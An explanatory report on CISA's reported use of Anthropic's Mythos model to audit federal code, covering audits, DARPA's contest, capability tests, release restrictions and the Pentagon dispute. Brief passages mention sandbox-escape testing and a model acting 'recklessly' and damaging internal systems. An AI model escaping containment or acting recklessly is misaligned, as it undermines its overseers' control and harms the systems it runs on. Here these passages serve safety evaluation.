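# CISA's use of Anthropic's Mythos to find vulnerabilities in federal government code

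## What CISA, Mythos and a source-code audit are

On 6 July 2026, Reuters reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was using Mythos, an AI model developed by the San Francisco company Anthropic, to search government code for security flaws. CISA is the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect federal civilian networks. The reporter, Raphael Satter, cited three unnamed people familiar with the matter. Neither CISA nor Anthropic confirmed the account to Reuters.

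### CISA and the agencies it protects

Each US government agency buys, builds and runs its own computer systems. CISA tries to keep them all above a minimum standard, which its web page *Federal Government* calls "a common baseline of security". An undated version of CISA's *Federal Civilian Executive Branch Agencies List* has about a hundred entries, from the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs down to the Marine Mammal Commission. The list does not include the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies.

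CISA's powers over these agencies come from a section of the U.S. Code, *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, which formally gives them to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The department can issue binding operational directives, which are standing orders to civilian agencies, and it can issue an emergency directive to a particular agency head when there is a serious threat. Since 2021 it has also been able to search federal systems for vulnerabilities without the agency's permission or knowledge. None of these powers extends to national security systems, or to military and intelligence systems whose compromise would cripple their owners' missions.

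The same law lets an agency head give the department information for cybersecurity purposes even if another law would forbid it, and this seems to cover source code. Satter did not report which of these powers CISA used for the scanning, or whether the agencies had volunteered their code.

CISA has authority over how civilian agencies handle security fixes. On 10 June 2026, the month before the Reuters story, CISA (2026) ordered them to rank fixes by four criteria: whether the affected machine is open to the public internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether an attack could be automated, and how much control a successful attack would give. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* reports a new three-day deadline for fixes, with more time for lower-risk flaws. According to the directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA publishes assessments for the last three criteria, but only for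 flaws with a number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A flaw found in an agency's own private code will normally have no such number, so someone has to assess it from scratch.

Each agency has to fix the flaws in its own systems. The U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* makes the head of each agency responsible for the security of its systems, including those that a contractor runs for it. The agency must follow CISA's directives, test its defences at least once a year and keep a process for planning and recording repairs. CISA can run security services for an agency that asks for them. But if CISA finds a flaw in a Department of Labor system, for example, it usually reports the flaw and may set a deadline, and Labor then has to change the code or get someone else to change it.

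### The Attack Surface Evaluation team

One of Satter's three sources said that CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team was doing the scanning. Satter described the team as a group that assesses digital security and runs hacking exercises across government. An "attack surface" is every point where an outsider could try to get into a system, such as a login page or a forgotten server still reachable from the internet.

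CISA has published a fair amount about this kind of work, but without attributing it to the team by name. Its slides from October 2023 (CISA, 2023) describe the Federal Attack Surface Testing programme, in which testers manually probe agencies' internet-facing systems for faults that automated scanners miss, then return to check that the repairs worked. *CISA hails progress on cyber risk visibility* (Federal News Network, 2023) reported that the programme had tested seven agencies by that point in the year and found flaws in the two most serious grades, "critical" and "high".

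The hacking exercises, known as "red team" exercises, go further, with security staff acting as attackers and trying to break in. CISA ran one against a large civilian agency over about eight months in 2023. Its team began by imitating a hostile state's hackers, and spent three of those months on technical work with the agency's staff.

USAJOBS's *Information Technology Cybersecurity Specialist (INFOSEC)*, a job advertisement that closed on 18 June 2026, sought people to attack federal networks with permission and to build AI-assisted tools for reconnaissance, code review and triage. It shows that CISA wanted people who could do this sort of work a few weeks before the Reuters story, but it doesn't mention the Attack Surface Evaluation team, so it isn't proof of the scanning project.

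Most of these tests probe a running system from the outside, while a source-code audit starts by reading the program's code.

### What a source-code audit involves

Programmers write software as text, called source code, which a computer turns into a working program. They keep this text in a code repository, which stores the current version and the history of every change. Auditing code means going through it to find mistakes. In a security audit, reviewers look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use to gain access, data or control. Many bugs, such as a column that prints in the wrong place, don't pose this risk.

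Suppose an agency runs a website where people can read letters about their benefits. Nearly every part of the site checks that a person is entitled to see a record before showing it. One page, added years later, checks only that the person has logged in, so one claimant might read another's letter.

A person or tool that notices this raises a flag, meaning a possible vulnerability that nobody has confirmed. The flag could be a false positive. For example, a separate piece of code may check every request to the site before the page runs, so the page needs no check of its own.

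A real flaw is exploitable if an attacker could use it in practice. If the page opens only on terminals inside a benefits office, where the clerks may read every letter anyway, nobody would gain much from the flaw. But if the page is open to the whole internet, the agency should drop other work and fix it. Sorting flags by whether they are real and how urgently they need fixing is called triage.

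Then somebody writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. Here it might be a single line. The agency has to test the patch and install it on the machines that run the website. Until it does, the letters remain exposed, even if the code in the repository has been fixed.

Automated tools for this work are much older than Mythos. A rule-based scanner checks code against a list of patterns that usually indicate a problem, such as a password written in the code, and reports every match. These scanners are fast and inexpensive, they give the same result every time, and a programmer can see which rule produced a flag. More elaborate scanners trace how data moves through a program, but they also depend on rules people wrote beforehand.

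The missing permission check is hard for a tool like that to find, because every line on the page is ordinary and there is no bad line to match. Someone could write a rule for this particular website requiring every page that fetches a letter to run the check first. But they would need to know how the site is supposed to work and think of the problem in advance.

A large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text and code, can review the page more as a human would. It can compare the page with its neighbours, notice that the others all check entitlement, search the rest of the repository in case the check happens elsewhere, and explain in plain language what seems to be wrong. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says recent models are getting better at "reading and reasoning about code", and gives the example of a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, on a line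 that automated testing tools had run five million times. Anthropic is describing its own product, though it adds that the maintainers have since patched the flaw.

This flexibility makes a model's mistakes less predictable than those of a rule-based scanner, though the scanner also produces false positives, often a great many. A model can misjudge what the programmer intended, or overlook the separate code that does the checking, and then convincingly describe a flaw that does not exist. It may also report different flaws on a second run.

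The details of how CISA set up its scans are not public. The nearest description, in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), is of a commercial product called Claude Security. The customer selects a repository, and the model scans it and returns a list of findings. Each finding has a category from a standard list of software weaknesses, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix. A human has to review and approve every patch. CISA may well work differently, partly because its staff are examining code that belongs to other agencies.

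### Whose code it is

"Government code" is a loose phrase. An agency's own repository can contain code written by its staff, by contractors and by people it doesn't know, and the agency's systems also depend on products whose code it has never seen.

In principle, code written by the agency's own programmers is the easy case, because they have the repository and can change the code. Those who still work there may also remember why it was written that way.

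An agency is legally responsible for its system even when the code is a contractor's, but the people who understand that code work for the contractor. The contract will largely determine whether the contractor must fix a flaw, how soon, and who pays. CISA's June 2026 directive does not bind contractors. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, CISA told agencies to review their contracts with the firms that support or operate their systems.

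A commercial product usually comes without its source code or any right to alter it. The agency can report a flaw to the vendor, wait for an update and install it, or stop using the product in the meantime. It cannot install updates to cloud services, because the software runs on the vendor's machines, so the government has to rely on its buying rules. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that clears cloud services for agencies to use, announced in June that its new rules on detecting and reporting vulnerabilities would become mandatory by 7 December 2026, to bring them into line with CISA's directive.

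Open-source components are software that anyone may read, use and change, and most modern programs contain some. An agency can patch its own copy straight away, but unless the project's maintainers accept the change, the agency will have to redo it with each new version, and everyone else who uses the component stays exposed. The maintainers are often volunteers or small foundations, as Anthropic points out, and may not have enough people to handle many security reports at once.

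The benefits website could easily involve all of these. A contractor might have written the faulty page using an open-source toolkit, with a commercial database behind it and a few scripts by agency staff connecting them. So you couldn't tell from a count of flaws in "government code" how many the government could fix by itself. Satter's report contained neither a count nor a breakdown by type of code.

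### Mythos, Fable and Project Glasswing

Mythos is a restricted-access line of models within Anthropic's Claude family. Anthropic announced the first, Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its skill at finding vulnerabilities to its strength in coding and reasoning. Anthropic held the model back from general release because the same skill would be just as useful to attackers.

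Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving vetted organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. It started with well-known organisations including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic gave more than 40 others access at the same time. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* used the name Project Glasswing only for the eleven big partners, but Anthropic came to use it for everyone with access.

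The purpose is to give defenders a head start. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that many other developers would have models of this class within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without adequate safeguards. It was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them vendors whose code governments rely on. Vendors may therefore find some flaws themselves, without CISA's involvement, in the commercial products that agencies use.

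Later in June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, uses separate AI systems called classifiers to screen requests. When a request touches on cybersecurity, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which lacks those cybersecurity safeguards, to replace Mythos Preview. It expected them to find the new model comparable or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price.

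Satter did not specify which version of Mythos CISA used. It was most likely Mythos Preview, since Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* reported in June that the agency had that model. However, CISA could have moved to Mythos 5 by the time of the Reuters story.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer version that again shares its underlying model with a public counterpart, Fable 5.2. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic began letting security teams apply for access to Mythos-class models through a broader scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. It said existing Glasswing members would move into Specialized Access, one of the program's three tiers.

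## From CISA's 2024 test of AI tools to the release of Mythos Preview

CISA first tested AI tools for finding vulnerabilities in late 2023 and early 2024, and its findings were lukewarm. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it thought the model was too good at similar work.

### CISA's pilot of 2023 and 2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, led to the test. The order gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to complete a pilot using AI, such as large language models, to help find and fix vulnerabilities in important civilian government systems. It gave the Pentagon the same task for national security systems. Within 270 days of the order, both departments had to report to the president's national security adviser and describe any vulnerabilities they had found and fixed with AI's help.

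CISA ran the civilian pilot. According to its short fact sheet, *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*, the agency examined whether existing detection products that used AI were better at detecting vulnerabilities than products that did not. This question was narrower than the order, which also covered fixing vulnerabilities.

CISA set four rules to get useful lessons in the time it had. The task needed a clear and testable definition of accuracy. The AI had to fit into a service that CISA already offered. Testing would focus on newer kinds of product, such as those using large language models, and the products had to be available by 31 December 2023.

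CISA tried the tools during security assessments of federal partners' networks and in a controlled environment. In a controlled test, testers can know beforehand which flaws are present, so they can count the ones a tool misses. They have no such list for a live network, but testing there shows whether a tool helps analysts in their work.

CISA concluded that AI was best used at that point to supplement and improve existing tools, not replace them. It also found that analysts sometimes needed a lot of time to learn a tool and might gain almost nothing from it, and that the tools were sometimes unpredictable in ways that were hard to troubleshoot. CISA supplied its report for delivery to the White House on 26 July 2024, the last day the order allowed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), published the same day, confirmed that both departments had reported their findings.

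CISA's public fact sheet doesn't name the products or count the flaws that any of them found, with or without AI, so readers can't tell whether the "negligible" gains came from one bad product or from most of them. It also lacks the description of flaws found and fixed that the order called for.

The cut-off date is the biggest limit on what CISA's pilot could show, because the results could not show what later models would do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Products built on models like those were limited by the models' weak skills.

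CISA was also testing whole products, so a disappointing result might come from the model, the software around it, or analysts who were new to both. It isn't clear that any of the tools read source code. The controlled tests may have been different, but the rule about existing services and the tests on partners' networks suggest that CISA was mostly probing running systems from outside. If so, the pilot is weak evidence about source-code audits, whatever its results.

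CISA seems to have understood that its findings would become outdated. It said that AI tools were constantly improving and that it would keep testing them. Its finding that the tools were unpredictable has probably held up best, since newer models are unpredictable too.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

While CISA was testing finished products, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was running the AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025), a contest to build new ones. *SoK* (2026), an academic study of the contest, describes the entries as fully autonomous systems that used large language models to find and patch vulnerabilities in real software written in C and Java.

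The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, which gave them a known list to check results against. DARPA (2024) reported that entries in the August 2024 semifinal together found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. They also found one real bug, in the database software SQLite. The finalists then had a year to improve their systems.

Seven teams competed in the final, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports the results. The teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code containing 63 planted flaws. They found 54 of the flaws, or 86%, compared with 37% at the semifinal a year earlier. They patched 43, which is 80% of the flaws they found and 68% of all the planted flaws, compared with 25% at the semifinal. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it, so the first version of the announcement implies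 lower percentages.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java code and six in C, and supplied 11 patches for real flaws. Every team found at least one real flaw. The software's maintainers had independently found and patched one of the 18. It is hard to say whether 18 is a good score, since nobody knows how many real flaws the code contained.

Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per competition task. DARPA compared this cost with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison slightly favors the teams' systems, because a competition task is not the same as a confirmed flaw and the $152 is unlikely to include the two years the teams spent building them.

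The totals combine the results of all seven teams, so an agency that installed the winning entry, from a team that included Georgia Tech and Samsung Research, should expect it to find fewer vulnerabilities.

Still, this was much stronger evidence than CISA had in 2024. DARPA knew what was in the code, the systems had to fix flaws as well as find them, and results in the same contest improved rapidly over a year. But it didn't really contradict CISA's first finding. Andrew Carney, who ran the programme, said the results showed the value of combining AI with other cyber defence techniques, which is close to what CISA had recommended.

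All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day of the announcement. DARPA then offered more prize money to finalists who used their systems on important open-source projects. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time this round ended in March 2026.

### Anthropic's evidence for Mythos Preview

The contest entries were built specifically to find flaws, but by early 2026 general-purpose models were getting good at it with much less help. IAPS's policy paper *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as a notable jump. The model found about 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to Axios. AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026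 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described how Anthropic's researchers had tested it over the previous weeks.

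They put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet and gave the model a short instruction to look for a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to check. It then either reported a flaw, with a demonstration, or reported that it had found nothing. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy checked the reports to filter out flaws that were real but trivial.

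Unlike DARPA, the researchers had no list of flaws to check the results against. They looked for unknown flaws because a model might reproduce a known one from its training data. Most of the software they described was open source, including operating systems, web browsers, and widely used libraries for video and encryption. They also examined some closed-source products offline, working from the finished programs because they did not have the source code.

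Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including at least one in every major operating system and browser. It described three examples that the maintainers had already patched. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The second was a combination of Linux flaws that could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The third was the FFmpeg flaw that automated tools had often missed. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

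These searches were fairly cheap compared with expert labour. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues pointed out that nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000.

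At launch, outside contractors working for Anthropic had checked 198 of the model's thousands of vulnerability reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated that, if this pattern held, the model had found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

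That condition may well not hold, because the 198 do not appear to be a random sample. Anthropic sent the most severe findings to the reviewers first. Agreement about severity also isn't quite the same as the share of flags that turn out to be real. Anthropic published that share in May, based on a much larger set of reports.

Outsiders could check very little of this in April. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, and Anthropic would not publish details of the rest while attackers could still use them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the unreleased reports. When Anthropic releases one of these reports, a matching fingerprint would prove that the company had the document in April, though not that the flaw was as serious as it claimed.

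Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied Mythos Preview, also gives results on standard tests. The model scored 0.83 on CyberGym, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6. CyberGym is a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw in open-source software from a general description. This is easier than a real audit in one important way, because the model is told that a flaw exists. On another set of security puzzles, Mythos Preview solved every puzzle in every attempt, so Anthropic no longer considered that test informative.

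In a third comparison, Carlini and colleagues ran several models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once. On ten fully patched targets, Mythos Preview reached the fifth step, where an attacker controls what the program does next.

All of these figures came from Anthropic, which built the model and would sell access to it. The patched flaws require the least trust in the company, because maintainers outside it accepted those flaws as real.

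### Tests by people outside Anthropic

AISI ran the main independent evaluation. The institute gave Mythos Preview security puzzles in which a model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI also built simulated networks to test whether a model could carry out a long attack. One simulates an attack on a company's network that takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is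 weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI cautioned that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once inside, but was not sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. A month later, AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version finished the corporate simulation in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten.

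Anthropic also gave an early version to unnamed outside testers. They reported that the model failed to find a new way to break out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, a sealed environment meant to contain a program.

Some security researchers thought Mythos's cyber capabilities were exaggerated. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews three arguments for that view. The security company AISLE reported that cheaper models could identify the same bugs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on benchmarks. Mythos also found only one low-severity bug in cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

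The AISLE result would be the most damaging if it held up, because it would mean the model mattered less than the decision to look for flaws. But telling a model where to look makes a great difference. A reply on LessWrong cites an experiment by another company, Semgrep, in which even leading models failed to identify the flaws when they worked in the same environment as Mythos without hints. According to the same reply, the smaller models in AISLE's follow-up rediscovered only the simpler of two flaws, not the one in OpenBSD.

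The comparison with GPT-5.5 seems right, and The Decoder reports that both models substantially exceeded AISI's faster trend. That is an argument against Mythos being unique, but not a reason to think it is weak. cURL is only one project, and Mozilla had the opposite experience with its Firefox browser. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. cURL may have fewer flaws left after years of careful attention.

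The evidence that Mythos Preview was a real advance looks fairly strong, but it is less clear how much of the advance would carry over to the work Reuters later described.

### From the tests to an agency's private code

AISI measured skill at attacking, which overlaps with auditing because both involve recognising weaknesses. But an attacker needs only one way in, and AISI did not test the auditor's task of finding as many flaws as possible without giving programmers too many false positives.

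Anthropic's searches were closer to an audit, but they concentrated on memory-safety errors, which made up most of the examples. In these errors, a program reads or writes a part of memory that it shouldn't. They are common in operating systems and browsers, and unusually easy to confirm because a standard tool can detect them when they happen. Anthropic used that tool to check 112 Firefox bugs found by the older Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

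The missing permission check on the benefits website is an example of what Carlini and colleagues call a logic bug: the program runs exactly as written but does something its owners did not intend. They reported that Mythos Preview had found many logic bugs, including ways to log in without a password. They also said they could not confirm these findings as reliably as memory errors, which they could confirm almost perfectly. At launch, nobody had patched any of the web application logic flaws they had disclosed. Websites and case-management systems probably have more logic bugs than memory errors. If so, the launch evidence was weakest for the flaws that many civilian agencies would care about most.

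Private code is also unfamiliar to the model. Anthropic trained it partly on public internet data, which may well have included popular open-source programs, their documentation and arguments about their old bugs, but probably not the code for an agency's internal payment system. An agency's application can be harder to run too, because it may need a database, a login service and connections to several other systems, while an open-source library will usually run by itself in a sealed environment. If the model can't run the program, it can't easily test its guesses, and people have to do more of the checking.

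But other differences may have made flaws easier for CISA to find. Anthropic's researchers chose heavily audited software, where people had already found most of the easy bugs. Far fewer people will have looked at an agency's private code, so it may contain more flaws and simpler ones. If the agencies handed over their repositories, CISA's task would also have been easier than Anthropic's work on closed-source products.

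The closest comparison is with companies that ran Mythos Preview on their own code. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet security and delivery network, set its system to over-report so that it would miss fewer flaws, and accepted a lot of noise. It still found that Mythos Preview's reports were less hedged, gave clearer steps for reproducing a flaw and took less work to triage. This is encouraging, but Cloudflare has many engineers who know its software well. An agency whose contractor wrote the code ten years ago might find such reports much harder to judge.

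### Why Anthropic restricted the release

Anthropic said it held the model back mostly because of the risk from attackers. The model's ability to find flaws was part of the concern, but Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about its ability to turn flaws into complete, working attacks.

Mythos Preview was much better than the previous model, Opus 4.6, at producing working attacks. Using flaws it had already found in Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack on the browser's JavaScript engine only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had set the model a task overnight and found a complete, working attack in the morning. A general release might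 therefore have given serious hacking ability to people who could never have acquired it themselves.

Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They drew a comparison with fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge amounts of random input to see whether it breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues thought the danger lay in the transition, when a model can find flaws much faster than people can fix them. Over 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched.

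Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would have similar models in six to 18 months. Axios added that OpenAI was already finalising one, also for limited release. Anthropic's restriction therefore seems more like a way to delay the spread of the ability than to prevent it.

The decision was also voluntary. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of commitments about catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. Anthropic said the policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, and it judged the catastrophic risks to be low. Graham told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, and that it chose how to launch the model based on feedback from a small group of early users.

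The model's behaviour, as Anthropic described it, was another reason for caution, though the company did not present it as the main one. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that most reliably behaved as the company intended. But it also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it acts recklessly. Before making an early version widely available to its staff, the company spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage internal systems.

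Anthropic ran classifiers to monitor for misuse by partners with access, but it did not use them to block requests, because legitimate security work can look very much like preparation for an attack. It planned to block the most dangerous requests in a general release, and wanted to test the new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage to the first users and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It also said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials. A company official told Axios that Anthropic had been briefing CISA and the Commerce Department, but would not say whether it had briefed the Pentagon. CISA did not receive the model at launch.

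## How CISA obtained access to Mythos, April to early July 2026

CISA got access to Mythos Preview around 10 June 2026, nine weeks after the model launched. In that time, Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, and the White House was deciding which civilian agencies could use the model. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying agency, already had access.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

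The dispute grew out of contract talks early in the year. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic wanted to rule out their use for mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how the government uses its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. It also thought Anthropic's categories of autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance were too vague, according to Axios'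 *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*.

On 27 February, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March, the government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Satter notes that the label had until then been for foreign companies suspected of helping spies.

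The government made the designation twice, under two laws. Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026) explains that section 3252 of Title 10 applies only to the Pentagon, while section 4713 of Title 41 covers the whole federal government. Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits, one in San Francisco against the section 3252 designation and both online orders, and one against the section 4713 designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, which has exclusive power to review that designation, according to Mondaq's *DoW and Anthropic Showdown Continues*.

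### What the courts blocked

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, which applies until a case is decided. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation. It did not mention the section 4713 designation. It also left the Pentagon free to stop using Anthropic's products and move to other suppliers by ordinary lawful means.

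Lin thought the Pentagon's stated reasons were probably a pretext for unlawful retaliation. According to Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026), she rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. The Pentagon had argued that the online posts had no legal standing and so were not causing Anthropic irreparable harm.

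Within hours, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the designation was still "in full force and effect" under section 4713. Breaking Defense reported that lawyers disagreed about this. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend that designation, according to an article reposted on longform.social. Satter wrote in July that a judge had blocked the blacklisting in March, but the judge had blocked only part of it.

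Trump's directive mattered most for CISA because it told civilian agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Axios reported in April that, with the directive blocked, Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts but could do business with the rest of the government while the case continued.

The two courts have since reached opposite conclusions. In August, Lin struck down the section 3252 designation in a final ruling. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Lin found "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found no retaliation and, Reuters reported, accepted Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

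Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law is meant for suppliers that might sabotage a product or extract data from it, and its history concerns hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, the latest step described in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). The Pentagon's chief technology officer had said in September that the department had shifted about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

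### Who had Mythos Preview in April

Two sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's newest model, by April, and one of them said other parts of the Pentagon were using it too. At the time, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using the model, but most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for vulnerabilities.

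The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, was reportedly also testing Mythos Preview. CISA did not have access, according to two sources cited in Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. The Treasury was negotiating for access. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who runs the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, was among the officials negotiating on behalf of civilian agencies.

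Officials were divided about Anthropic. One told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use its products. Another said the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model, but accused the company of "fear tactics" over Mythos's hacking ability. In April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met with the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary and discussed government use of Mythos. Both sides called the meeting productive.

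The federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, emailed agencies that month to say the administration was working on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). Some people took this as a sign that agencies would soon get Mythos. A spokesperson for the Office of Management and Budget, where Barbaccia works, replied that the office was giving nobody access and had no policy process under way.

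Barbaccia was cautious about Mythos. On 28 April he said he had seen only evaluations and benchmark tests, which he called "laboratory learnings", according to CyberScoop's *Federal CIO cautious on Anthropic’s Mythos despite planned rollout* (2026). He expected the model to make a novice attacker more efficient, but thought "the jury is still out" on how it would perform against a network with human defenders and working alarms.

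AISI had much the same reservation about its own tests, but it matters less for a source-code audit, where there are no defenders to evade. Barbaccia also pointed out that a flaw someone could exploit only during a few nanoseconds while a computer starts up may not be worth fixing first, which matters more for CISA's purposes.

Barbaccia also said that no federal agency had deployed Mythos yet, which seems to conflict with Axios' report about the NSA. He may have meant only civilian agencies, he may not have counted testing as deployment, or he may not have known what the NSA was doing.

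### The wait for guidance

By early June, some agencies' technology chiefs had lost patience with the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026). Some chiefs wanted to know how to use Mythos to scan for flaws, and others wanted to know why they couldn't have it. One source said there was a "general prohibition" on engaging further with Anthropic. Another said nobody had briefed them on the model. Anthropic had held its own briefings for the technology chiefs in early May.

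A fourth source said the frustration varied between agencies and that the cyber director's office had in some cases lobbied for wider access. The source also said Mythos was "not some magical silver bullet", because agencies would still have to check whatever it flagged and decide how to respond. The office did not respond to Defense One's request for comment.

### The June executive order

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. In May, he had called off a signing ceremony for an earlier version, telling reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it". SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) says technology executives had reportedly pushed back against that version, and that the order he signed was narrower.

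The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 30 days to issue directives and guidance. These were to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, create or expand programmes that offer AI-enabled defensive tools, and help agencies get cybersecurity tools, including "covered frontier models" where appropriate. CISA was also to help state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks.

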